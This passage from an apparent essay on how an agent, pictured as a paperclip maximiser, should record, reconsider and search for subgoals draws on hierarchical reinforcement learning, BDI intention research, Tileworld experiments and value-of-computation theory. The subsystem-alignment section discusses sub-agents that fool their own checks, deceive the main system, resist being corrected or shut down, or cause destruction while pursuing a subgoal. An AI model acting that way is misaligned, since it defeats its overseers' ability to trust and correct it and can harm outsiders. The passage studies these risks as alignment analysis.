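Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and every move carries a penalty of 1. The two subtasks are leaving the left room and then reaching the goal. The robot is 2 moves from the goal after leaving by the upper door and 6 moves away after leaving by the lower door.

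Suppose the robot can leave the room by the lower door in 2 moves or by the upper door in 4. The goal is 6 moves from the lower door and 2 from the upper door. The first subtask ends as soon as the robot is out of the room, so its best policy is to use the lower door. In the second subtask, the robot takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Both subtasks are solved optimally, but the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves, while the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6.

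Dietterich calls a plan recursively optimal if the system carries out each subtask as well as it can, given how it carries out the subtasks below it. A plan is hierarchically optimal if it is the best overall plan that the division into subtasks allows. The 8-move trip is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the same division allows the 6-move trip. If the programmer divides a task badly, a plan that the division rules out could be better than both kinds, but here no possible plan is better than the 6-move trip.

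The programmer can repair the first subtask by scoring the upper exit at −2 and the lower exit at −6. Leaving by the upper door is then worth −4 − 2 = −6 and by the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot goes to the upper door. Like an ideal potential, these two scores contain all the information about the rest of the trip that the subtask requires. But somebody has to solve the second room first to get the scores right. Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses and revising them after each solution, which leads to a hierarchically optimal plan. However, the system then has to solve the subtasks repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the whole problem undivided.

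A badly defined subtask can do much more harm than two wasted moves. Suppose the robot can also move left, and the programmer decides that the subtask for the right room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it resembles the one for the left room. But from most places in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door. It then follows the left room's subtask and returns to the right room. The robot repeats this cycle forever, even though both subtasks succeed every time.

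A paperclip maximiser could make the same mistakes on a larger scale. It might use one routine to get steel for its factories, repair shops and building sites. To serve them all, the routine has to ignore what the steel is for, so it may deliver to the cheapest depot even when the only factory short of steel is on the other side of the country.

A system can recover some of what it loses this way if, after learning, it recalculates which action looks best at every step instead of following each subtask until it ends. It does this using the values it has stored for all the subtasks. It therefore needs good estimates for every state at every level of the hierarchy, not just for the states in which a subtask might start or end, and getting them takes considerably more exploration, computation and memory. Dietterich found many problems in which the policy improved enough to justify these extra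 demands.

### Stairs without a house

The robot's first subtask doesn't account for the rest of the trip, but it doesn't resist correction either. A part that could make its own plans might try to prevent people from correcting it. *Embedded Agency*, a survey by Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of building a unified agent whose subsystems don't work against it or each other.

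In one of their examples, an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time thinking about how to make money, and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The two agents now have different goals, so the sub-agent might suggest plans that seem only to make money but in fact destroy the world to make even more of it. The main agent would have to examine the plans closely to catch this, but it presumably created the sub-agent to avoid thinking about money all the time.

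Their other example is an agent that builds houses, which should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, since that sub-agent would have no reason to leave space for a kitchen. The sub-agent should care about stairs only in the context of houses, so that its subgoal still points back to the main goal. But if the sub-agent had to understand everything about houses to do this, the agent would contain a second house-builder, and splitting up the task would have saved nothing. For the robot in the two rooms, two numbers were enough to point the subtask back to the main goal. It's hard to think of a message that short from which a stair-builder could learn what makes a good house.

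A capable sub-agent could learn to satisfy whatever check is applied to its results, so checking is not enough. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to do a task without giving it a reason to merely convince the rest of the system that it is doing so. They imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge its own performance. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, it may find fooling that part easier than doing well. They admit that this design is not very realistic, but advise that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts.

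Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might not be that hard for subsystems that humans design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. They worry more about parts that nobody designed. Once an agent has split a problem up as far as it knows how, it has to try many solutions and keep whatever works, which may be a program with its own goal. A maximiser that wrote out each of its subgoals would avoid some of this danger, as long as it never had to search for a solution it could not write out.

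### Small jobs

In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier online version of the same account, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument seems to assume that sub-agents have long-term goals. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only normal strategies.

He gave his own writing as an example. When he writes a post, he tries to write a good post and doesn't usually think about how it contributes to his overall goals. Yet he does not recheck every word or make every sentence as short as possible. He wasn't sure why, but thought he might judge any strategy he has not used before by his overall goals, or that a time limit might be part of the subgoal. Either way, he thought it would be wrong to say he had a long-term preference for the best possible post.

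The maximiser could treat its purchasing department in the same way, giving it one afternoon, a fixed budget and a list of approved dealers, and allowing it only to place ordinary orders. The department could not corner the world market in steel, and it would have little reason to resist being closed down, because its job ends that evening. Such limits seem a good answer to the money-making sub-agent, whose plan to destroy the world needs time, unusual methods and a wide choice of actions.

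Shah's limits reduce how much harm a part can do, but they don't make its subgoal fit the main goal any better. They don't help the robot in the two rooms much. Leaving the room is a short task with only a few permitted moves, all of them ordinary, and the robot still goes to the wrong door.

Two other commenters disagreed in a similar way. The commenter nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models for a living, said that engineers already handle many mismatches between a part's target and their own real aims. They added that if a part can only choose which items from a list to show a user, not much could go wrong even if it were superhumanly intelligent. David Manheim replied that the main system cannot pass its full objective to the part, which is a problem whether the part is very smart or very dumb.

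Manheim also gave an example of a harmful action that serves a reasonable subgoal. A self-driving car lacks information about whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles per hour usually injures or kills them. Better information would help it weigh risks, but it should not hit people to find out. A time limit would not prevent such an experiment, which takes only a moment. Restricting the car to approved actions might prevent it, if someone had thought to exclude this one.

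The restriction to normal strategies is the most promising of Shah's limits, because it doesn't require anyone to list the bad actions beforehand. A part could use familiar methods freely and refer unfamiliar ones, such as Yudkowsky's steam shovel, to the whole system, which would judge them by the main goal. But the part would need to recognise unfamiliar methods, and even a familiar method can become harmful when circumstances change. For example, a dealer who was reliable last year may now be selling brittle steel, and ordering from him would still look normal.

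## What must the system know about each of its subgoals?

A purchasing department that orders from a dealer whose steel has turned brittle may be good at buying steel but have no record of why it needs the steel, why it chose this dealer, or what news should make it stop. Such a record would be meta-level knowledge, which is what a system knows about its own goals, plans and reasoning, as distinct from what it knows about the world.

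The term comes from *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977), which defined it as knowledge about knowledge. Davis and Buchanan built a program called TEIRESIAS to work with if-then rules like those in MYCIN, a system that gave advice on infectious diseases. When an expert typed in a new rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a summary it had compiled from the existing rules. In one example, translated from medicine into investment, the expert enters a rule for recommending high-technology investments. The rule mentions the client's tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market. Most of the existing rules that mention those two things also mention the client's experience, so the program offers to add the missing condition. It can find the gap without understanding investment, because it only has to count which conditions tend to occur together.

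Davis and Buchanan also suggested that a program might record such things as how useful a piece of knowledge is likely to be, where it applies, how long it takes to use and what side effects it has. A maximiser would need a similar record for each of its subgoals. People also reason about what they know, and Barr (1979), in *Meta-Knowledge and Cognition*, described this as common in human thought.

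### What to record with an order for wire

Suppose the purchasing department has to get wire to the maximiser's northern factory. Work on plans and intentions, together with Yudkowsky's idea that a subgoal is a belief about what leads to the main goal, suggests five things that should go with the order, though no single author lists them all.

| What to record | Entry for the wire order |
|---|---|
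| What the subgoal is for | Keeping the northern factory making clips through March |
| Which belief links it to that purpose | The machines there work, and will run out of wire in ten days |
| What counts as done | 40 tonnes of usable wire in the factory's store |
| What it may cost or damage | At most $60,000; leave the repair fund and finished clips alone |
| When to check it again | After any breakdown or sharp price rise, and otherwise every Monday |

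If the department does not know what the wire is for, it can keep working on the order after the wire is no longer needed. The maximiser might close the northern factory, and a department told only to deliver 40 tonnes of wire there would not know to cancel. The department could not judge substitutes either. If another factory had half-finished clips to spare, sending those might keep the northern factory busy for less money, but a department that knows only about wire would have no reason to send them.

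Knowing the wire's purpose does not help the department much unless it also knows the belief that links the wire to that purpose. Suppose the northern factory falls idle. The department knows that the wire is meant to keep the factory running, so it sends more. But the factory is idle because a motor has burnt out, and the maximiser already has the repair report on file. If the order had included the belief that the machines were working, the report would have contradicted that entry, and the system could have looked up every other order that depended on the same belief.

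The system must know when each subgoal is done. Without a standard for this, a department assigned to buy wire may keep buying more than can be used, or stop at the first delivery even if the wire is unusable. The standard also has to specify how certain the department must be that it has finished. Bostrom's agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips had reason to keep checking them because it had no more useful way to spend its effort. A maximiser can always put that effort into making more clips, so it should tell the department to stop counting wire once another count would lose more clips than it could save.

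The entry on cost and damage rules out ways of achieving the subgoal that hurt the main goal. A department told only to get wire as cheaply as possible could straighten the maximiser's own paperclips, if they were the cheapest source. More probably, it would spend the money that the maximiser had set aside for repairs.

All four entries can go out of date. A department that never rechecks them will act on some that are no longer true, but if it rechecks them before every telephone call, it will have little time left to order wire.

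### Plans that resist reconsideration

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that the world changes while an agent deliberates. The longer the agent deliberates, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date when it finishes. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that people cope with this by forming intentions, which are commitments to a plan of action. In the paper, he and two AI researchers turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent.

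In this theory, a plan saves the agent thought in two ways. It gives the agent a definite problem to work on, so someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out whether to borrow it or buy it. It also screens out options, so someone who has decided to attend a meeting need not consider anything that would make her miss it. Bratman and colleagues call this screening a filter, and it has to take much less reasoning than deliberation or it would save nothing. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, so it would let through some options that conflict with the plan and block some that do not.

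Plans should also be partial. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with, and there is little point in settling such details early when circumstances may change. Leaving details open can also prevent conflicts between plans. Spending all your cash at lunch is incompatible with a plan to pay cash for a book afterwards, but compatible with a plan merely to buy the book. Similarly, if the maximiser plans to have wire in the factory by the 20th, it can change dealers without giving up the plan. But it must choose a dealer in time for the wire to arrive. Bratman and colleagues call this means-end coherence, the requirement that an agent fill in its plan as far as it believes necessary to carry it out.

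A committed agent may look as if it has started to value its subgoals for their own sake. The ideal maximiser in the machine example dropped its plan as soon as it learned that the machine was wasteful, whereas Bratman's agent may decline even to consider a better option. But besides the filter, the design has an override, which is a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan despite its commitment.

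The paper illustrates the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to mend a dead screen, bringing a replacement tube. In one version, it finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. It reconsiders, turns the contrast up and saves an expensive tube. In another, it discovers that the old tube is repairable. It compares repair with replacement and finds that repair is slightly better, but the comparison takes so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to the next job.

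In a third version, the site has a spare tube of a slightly different kind that would have been slightly better, but Rosie uses the one it brought without comparing them. Bratman and colleagues say the robot can't be criticised for this if comparing the tubes would have held up more important work. In that case it is not a diversion either, because stopping to compare them would have served Rosie's main goal less well.

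No designer can make the override right every time. If Rosie reconsiders whenever it sees an alternative to an expensive tube, it will sometimes waste an afternoon, and if it never compares tubes that are nearly alike, it will sometimes miss a better one. Making either mistake rarer tends to make the other more common. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect override, which deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, might as well adopt the new option without deliberating.

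### When a subgoal should lapse

Bratman's theory explains why an agent should keep to a plan. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, used formal logic to specify when the agent should abandon it. Their central concept is the persistent goal. An agent has one when it believes that some state does not yet hold, has the goal that the state will hold later, and will not drop that goal until it believes either that the state has been reached or that it never can be.

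*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991; BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) describes an agent that may drop a goal only in these two cases as fanatically committed. The commitment can also be relative to a reason, in which case the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that the reason no longer holds.

A maximiser's subgoals need the third condition. Suppose the northern factory has closed while the wire is still on its way. The department has not yet achieved its goal of getting wire to the factory, and the goal is still possible because the lorry can get there. A fanatically committed department would deliver 40 tonnes of wire to an empty building, but one that holds the goal only because the factory needs wire can cancel the order.

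How the system states the reason for a subgoal affects both how easily it can check the reason and whether the reason lapses when it should. "The northern factory needs wire" is easy to check, but it would remain true even if the money could make more clips elsewhere, so the department would stick with a purchase that was no longer worth making. The maximiser could instead give the reason as "this order is the best use of the money". That reason lapses exactly when a better use appears, but to check it, the system must compare the order with everything else it could buy, which is the deliberation the plan was meant to save.

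All three conditions also concern what the agent believes. A department that never checks whether the factory is still open will keep believing that it is. Cohen and Levesque's definition does not specify how often to check.

### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers have used experiments to try to answer the question of how often. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world for this purpose, in which a robot carries tiles across a grid to holes that appear and disappear. They expected the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on the kind of world the agent was in.

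*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment can make an agent more effective, even though a committed agent sometimes passes up a better target.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison on a grid 20 squares wide, where the agent scored 10 points for each hole it reached. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 units of time, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. The researchers varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, on a scale from 1 to 80, and whether making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Each trial lasted 15,000 steps, and they measured success by the agent's score as a fraction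 of the score it could have achieved.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. The bold agent's advantage is a little surprising, since the cautious agent lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it fits the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan if the world is unlikely to change much.

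The cautious agent did worst when planning took 4 steps, because it made a new plan before every move. It would take 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps to reach a stationary hole ten squares away, while a bold agent would plan once and arrive after 4 + 10 = 14 steps.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's test in a richer Tileworld. The agent had to keep itself fuelled and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, so it had more to deliberate about. Pollack tried 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was statistically significant except in the slowest world, where scores varied widely, and the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

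The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, then peaked and shrank. Pollack attributes this to two effects that both increase with the rate of change. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to think about them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, and each opportunity it misses matters more. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed had no effect on its score.

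The finding that caution wins in fast worlds came from trials in which planning took no time, whereas Pollack's agents lost time whenever they reasoned. This difference may explain why Pollack's results seem to contradict that finding. The two studies also used different worlds, so a rate of 28 in one does not correspond to 28 in the other.

These results suggest that a maximiser should not check every subgoal on the same schedule. It should check a steel order more often than a warehouse lease when steel prices change hourly, unless each check takes so long that the price has changed again by the time it ends. But the experiments are much simpler than running a steel business. Pollack calls the Tileworld deliberately artificial, and an agent with a few kinds of task on a grid has far less to reconsider than a company with a thousand suppliers.

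### Letting the agent set the schedule

In the earlier experiments, the designers fixed the agent's degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided at each step whether to reconsider. It treated deliberation as one more action with an expected value, an idea they took from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald.

In the Tileworld, the decision comes down to a simple comparison. Let *d* be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, *D* the average distance from the agent to a square on the grid, and *n* the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps going if

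*d* < *D* / *n*

and otherwise reconsiders. Say the average distance is 12 squares and the agent's hole is 5 squares away. If two holes have probably appeared, *D* / *n* is 6, so the agent carries on. If three have appeared, it is 4, and the agent stops to look for a nearer one. As more holes appear, the agent has to be closer to its own hole for carrying on to make sense.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent however fast the world changed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It became less committed as the world changed faster and as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge suggest that the effect of planning time arises because the world can change more while a slow planner is planning, so the agent has to replan sooner.

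The agent could do all this only because the experimenters had told it how fast holes appeared and disappeared, and these rates never changed. A maximiser would have to estimate for itself how often dealers go bad or factories close, and notice when its estimates were out of date. Later work has kept looking for general principles. Van Zee and Icard developed several more strategies for a Tileworld agent in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani treats the question of when an agent ought to undo a commitment as one for normative theory.

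The system could also watch for particular events instead of reconsidering at intervals. Schut and Wooldridge describe a method by Veloso, Pollack and Cox called rationale-based monitoring, in which the agent tracks the features of the world its plan depends on and considers replanning when one of them changes. The second entry in the wire order could list these features. If the order depends on the machines working, the system should watch for breakdowns at that factory and can ignore breakdowns elsewhere. Schut and Wooldridge object that the choice of features depends heavily on the domain, so a method that works for factories may be little help in deciding what to watch in a currency market.

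### The cake and the restaurant

The entry on cost and damage is the hardest to fill in because a subgoal might damage so many things. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that much of this entry comes with the subgoal, without anyone having to write it out.

They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person does not mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, so getting some becomes a subgoal, and now a melted oven would be a problem, as would breaking the eggs or spilling the milk in the rush to the shop. Unlike baking the cake, getting cocoa therefore carries an implicit constraint that it must not make the other subgoals much harder to achieve.

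Their restaurant example extends the idea from baking one cake to working in a busy kitchen. Somebody fetching cocoa may not know what everyone else is cooking, but can fairly guess that they will need the stove, the counters and the clean pans, and that blocking access to these would be a bad way to get cocoa. By the same reasoning, a purchasing department that understood its wire order as part of a larger plan would leave factories, repair funds and finished clips alone, even if the order mentioned none of them.

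This usefully corrects the picture of a subgoal as a small terminal goal. It also follows from the expected-utility formula, under which a plan that gets the cocoa but loses the oven scores badly. The hard part is getting a limited system, or one of its parts, to respect the constraint.

A person baking a cake knows that it needs eggs, but a subsystem that knew only about cocoa would not, even if its task were labelled a subgoal. David Manheim's objection that a main system cannot pass its full objective to a part also applies here. The restaurant example reduces the problem somewhat, because a general idea of what kitchens need is easier to pass on than every recipe, though that general idea will leave out anything unusual about tonight's menu.

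A constraint against wrecking other subgoals also doesn't specify how much of one subgoal is worth giving up for another. Dietterich's robot broke nothing when it left the first room by the nearer door. To choose the other door, it had to know that the nearer one would add more moves later than it saved. The constraint also cannot be absolute, because the baker should be willing to break one egg to get the last tin of cocoa in town if there are enough eggs left.

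The word "friendlier" in the title is open to a further objection. The constraint protects things only while they serve the same terminal goal. The baker has no reason to spare a neighbour's oven that the cake does not require. A maximiser that followed the constraint perfectly would look after its own steelworks while getting ore, but might flatten a town that produced nothing it needed. This matters a great deal for safety, but it does not weaken the argument as an answer to diversion, since a system that harms outsiders in this way is still serving its main goal.

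### How much of this is bookkeeping?

Once someone has filled in the five entries, much of the remaining work is clerical. A database can record that an order serves the northern factory and flag the order when the factory closes. It can compare deliveries with the target, refuse payments above $60,000 and bring the order up for review on Monday. TEIRESIAS updated the relevant parts of its rule summary whenever an expert changed the rules, and a maximiser could keep a similar index of which subgoals depend on which beliefs. Statistics may even partly determine when to review a subgoal, if the system has good records of how often things go wrong.

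Filling in the entries is harder. To write "usable wire", the system has to know what makes wire usable in these machines. To list what an order might damage, it has to foresee ways of getting wire that nobody has tried. It also has to connect reports that use different words. For example, a note that the northern site will have no electricity until April makes the order pointless, even if the words "wire", "machines" and "clips" don't appear in it. The system needs some knowledge of how factories run to see this.

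The belief behind the order also rests on other beliefs that no one would think to record. Even if the machines work and the store is empty, the wire is useful only if the roads are open, the staff are at work and the building is standing. A monitor that watched only the recorded belief would miss a flood that closed the road. The system could add the road, the bridge, the fuel supply and the weather to its list, but the list would never be complete.

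## Can it find the right subgoals without endless search?

No list could include everything that might make an order for wire pointless, and a list of everything the maximiser could do instead of ordering wire would be even longer. It could melt down old clips, lease a mine or design a clip that uses less steel, but most of its options, such as learning the violin, wouldn't help it make clips. A capable system has to find the few useful options without examining all the useless ones.

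Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI research, described a problem as a test that recognises solutions together with a generator that produces candidates. In chess, a program can easily test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. The maximiser has the same difficulty. It can count paperclips, but it can't work out from the count alone what to do next.

### Starting from what is missing

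Newell and Simon worked on generators in the 1950s with the programmer Cliff Shaw. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) presents the result, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Many of GPS's basic ideas came from records of people thinking aloud while they solved problems.

GPS used means-ends analysis. The program compared its present state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for a method that usually reduced that kind of difference. If it could not use the method yet, making the method usable became a subgoal, which the program handled in the same way.

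In one early exercise, GPS had to derive "Q or P, and S" from "S, and if not P then Q". It detected that S was in the wrong place, so it applied a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and". It then detected an "if" where the goal had an "or", so it applied a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swapped P and Q to complete the derivation.

A paperclip maximiser could work in a similar way. Suppose it has steel rods and needs clips. A bending machine would remove the difference in shape, but it takes only thin wire, so thinning the rods becomes a subgoal. A wire-drawing machine would thin them, but it has no electricity, so getting electricity becomes another subgoal. Nobody had to list these subgoals in advance, and the system didn't have to consider unrelated actions such as taking violin lessons. The system also records what each subgoal is for.

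The system can also work backwards from the goal. The Logic Theorist, an earlier program by the same researchers, started with the theorem it had to prove and looked for statements from which the theorem would follow in one step. If it had not yet proved any of them, proving one became a new problem. Working backwards helps when many actions lead away from the start but few lead to the goal. Searching forwards for the twenty-step plan, with ten choices at each step, involves 10²⁰ sequences. If only two actions could have led to each state, searching backwards involves 2²⁰, or about a million.

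Both methods need a definite goal state, and "as many paperclips as possible" isn't one. The maximiser could set a target, such as a million clips by June, and work back from that. But it would then have to compare the plan with plans for other targets, or it might stop at a million when it could have made two million. It could also look for whatever is currently limiting production and treat that as the difference to reduce. This would find many useful subgoals, but it would miss an entirely new way of making clips.

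### Knowing where the stages are

Splitting that plan into four five-step stages cuts the search to 4 × 10⁵ sequences, but only if the system already knows the three states where one stage ends and the next begins. If it has 1,000 candidates for each of these states and has to search onwards from all of them, it must examine about 3 × 10⁸ sequences. With a billion candidates for each, it must examine about 3 × 10¹⁴. If the right states are not among the candidates, it may not find a good plan at all.

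GPS had the same need for knowledge. Its table linked differences to methods, and the program could not find a useful subgoal if the table lacked a suitable method. Similarly, a maximiser that had never encountered electricity could not set itself the subgoal of getting it just by noticing that a machine was not running.

Newell and Simon argue that intelligence depends on finding patterns in the problem. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could search for them more intelligently than any other, though one might be luckier. At the other extreme, a program solving a simple algebraic equation can identify which unwanted term to remove next and go straight to the answer. Most problems are in between. Selecting more promising actions reduces the number of branches at each step, but usually only delays the point at which there are too many sequences to search. If the maximiser could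 rule out half of its ten actions at each of 20 steps, it would still have 5²⁰ sequences to examine, or about 95 trillion.

Strong chess players avoid much of this search by recognising positions. Newell and Simon report that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while some programs of the time explored a million. They estimate that playing at master level may require about 50,000 stored patterns, along with the moves associated with each. Similarly, a maximiser that had already learned many patterns would need only a short search. It might recognise that a supplier is about to go bankrupt and immediately think of buying its stock.

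### When more thought is worth its cost

Even with only a few promising plans, the system has to decide how carefully to compare them. It can treat deliberation as an action, as Russell and Wefald proposed and the adaptive Tileworld agent did. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a calculation and then continuing as well as possible, minus a penalty for all the calculations involved. When no calculation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act.

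If the system will do only one more calculation *c*, this becomes

VOC(*c*) = E[highest expected utility after *c*] − highest expected utility now − cost of *c*.

The E is the average over the calculation's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, derives the same quantity for search programs whose calculations matter only for their effect on the final decision and the resources they use.

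Suppose the maximiser's best plan is to build the machine that promises 1,280 clips on average. A rival plan would make 1,500 clips with probability 0.25 and 1,100 otherwise, so its average is 0.25 × 1,500 + 0.75 × 1,100 = 1,200. Without further thought, the system should build the machine. But suppose it could find out which figure is right for the rival. It would then switch to the rival if the answer was 1,500 and keep to the machine if the answer was 1,100, so it could expect

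0.25 × 1,500 + 0.75 × 1,280 = 1,335 clips.

Finding out is therefore worth 55 clips, minus the number the system could have made with the time and electricity the calculation takes. If it could have made 20, it should do the calculation, for a net gain of 35. If it could have made 60, it should build the machine without finding out.

Liu (1999), summarising a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two cases in which a computation is not worth doing. In the first, the time it takes loses more than the result gains, as when the system could have made 60 more clips in the time it spent calculating. In the second, the result cannot change the system's choice. If the rival could make at most 1,250 clips, for example, the system would build the machine whatever it found out, so even a very informative calculation would be worth nothing.

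Tuisov shows that this difference between information and value can be very large. In some problems, always choosing the most informative calculation gains only a tiny fraction of what the best calculation would. A maximiser that chose its research this way would be diverted into collecting knowledge that had no prospect of leading to more clips.

### Deciding how to decide

The system had to do a calculation to work out that finding out was worth 55 clips, and that calculation took time too. Perhaps it should first have worked out whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would take another calculation, and so on, so the system could go on calculating for ever and never order any wire.

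The mathematician I. J. Good used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their calculations perfectly before they act. But according to Tuisov, finding the best way to allocate computation is generally as hard as the search it was meant to shorten. To avoid an endless regress of calculating what to calculate, a real system therefore has to follow some rule without first working out whether to follow it.

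One such rule is to assume that each calculation will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) call this policy myopic in *Selecting Computations*, and point out that it tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one calculation. Suppose the rival plan makes 1,500 clips if a dealer and a machine are both reliable, and 1,100 otherwise. Each has an independent 50% chance of being reliable, and checking either reduces output by 15 clips. If the system checks only the dealer and finds it reliable, the rival's average rises to 1,300, just 20 more than the plan the system already has. The check therefore adds an average of only 0.5 × 20 = 10 clips, so the myopic system doesn't make it.

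A system that looked further ahead would check the dealer and, if the dealer was reliable, check the machine too. The expected gain would still be 55 clips, minus an average of 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 for the checks, leaving 32.5. The myopic rule can go wrong only by stopping too soon. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends another calculation, the best possible policy would also continue calculating.

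They also prove that the best policy's average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the value lost to each calculation. If knowing everything relevant would be worth 55 clips and each calculation means making 5 fewer clips, the best policy makes at most 11 calculations on average.

It may make many more checks if it is unlucky and each new piece of evidence about a plan cancels out the one before. Whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, another check is worth the resources it uses, so the system may use more resources on the decision than the decision was ever worth. The system has not been diverted, because each check was worth making at the time, though an observer might think it had become obsessed with checking.

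The maximiser can also stop the regress by reasoning in advance. Furcy (1999), summarising another chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, reports that Russell and Wefald insist on the importance of compilation, or turning the results of reasoning into ready-made responses. If the maximiser has repeatedly found that small orders are not worth a second quotation, it can adopt a rule never to seek one for an order under $500. The adaptive Tileworld agent also used a ready-made rule, and never had to consider whether applying it was worth the effort.

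Such a rule may be wrong or out of date. The system can set aside time to review it, but then it needs another rule for how often to do so. Because of this regress, a limited system cannot justify every step of its thinking before taking it. People can't either, but they still manage to achieve subgoals such as buying steel.

### Heylighen's obstacles

All these calculations start with a few plans worth comparing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a system with a single fixed utility function could not narrow its options down to those few, at least in the real world.

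Heylighen's argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what is relevant to a decision without first examining everything. (The philosophers Müller and Cannon also write about frames, but they ask whether a system could question its own goal.) Heylighen illustrates the problem with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that chooses each word from 10,000 options could write 10²⁰⁰⁰ different 500-word answers. The problem is worse in the real world, because there is no limit to what could happen next.

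Living things cope, he says, because their values determine what they notice. He borrows the term "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection by rejecting a bad action before it does harm. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to be poisoned to learn that the berry was dangerous. Evolution has produced many such selectors, from taste and pain to fear and curiosity in humans. They work locally, often conflict, and never add up to a single score.

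According to Heylighen, language models have acquired something similar from human writing. They produce a plausible continuation of the text so far, without listing and scoring every possible answer, and what is plausible depends on what human writers believed and valued. If somebody asks a model to design an efficient paperclip factory, it will suggest machines and materials but not human flesh. On this account, the model chooses each step because it seems reasonable in context, and how well the step serves the overall goal is not the final test.

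A strict maximiser would have no such filter. Heylighen thinks this would make the broad subgoals of instrumental convergence impossible to carry out, however intelligent the agent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, he argues, a system would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs, meteorites and every human being. It would need a strategy against each, and the strategies would interfere with each other. Replacing wooden beams with metal ones keeps out termites but lets in rust, and replacing the metal with concrete risks concrete rot.

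### Approximate pursuit of one goal

A system can pursue a single goal well without examining all these possibilities, which Heylighen is right to say no physical system could do. His own example of chess shows this, since a chess program has only one goal and nobody has examined all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using brute force, which Newell and Simon had doubted in 1976 was a promising way to play good chess. Even Deep Blue could not search every line to the end of the game.

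Everything relevant to a chess position is on the board or in the rules, so a chess program has a huge number of sequences to search but, unlike a maximiser in the steel business, does not have to discover what kinds of things might matter. Heylighen acknowledges that rules of thumb can make a large search manageable, but objects that they usually depend on knowledge of a particular kind of problem and do not obviously carry over to others. For example, a good estimate of a chess position does not help the maximiser deal with a strike at a steelworks.

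However, Heylighen also describes a filter that works across many subjects, which language models learn from text. A maximiser could use this filter to generate plans and its utility function to choose between them. For example, it might generate twenty plausible plans for dealing with the strike, estimate how many clips each would lead to, and choose the plan with the highest estimate. A utility function specifies how good an outcome is but leaves open how the system finds plans. Heylighen seems to assume that a system with one utility function must also use it to do all the searching.

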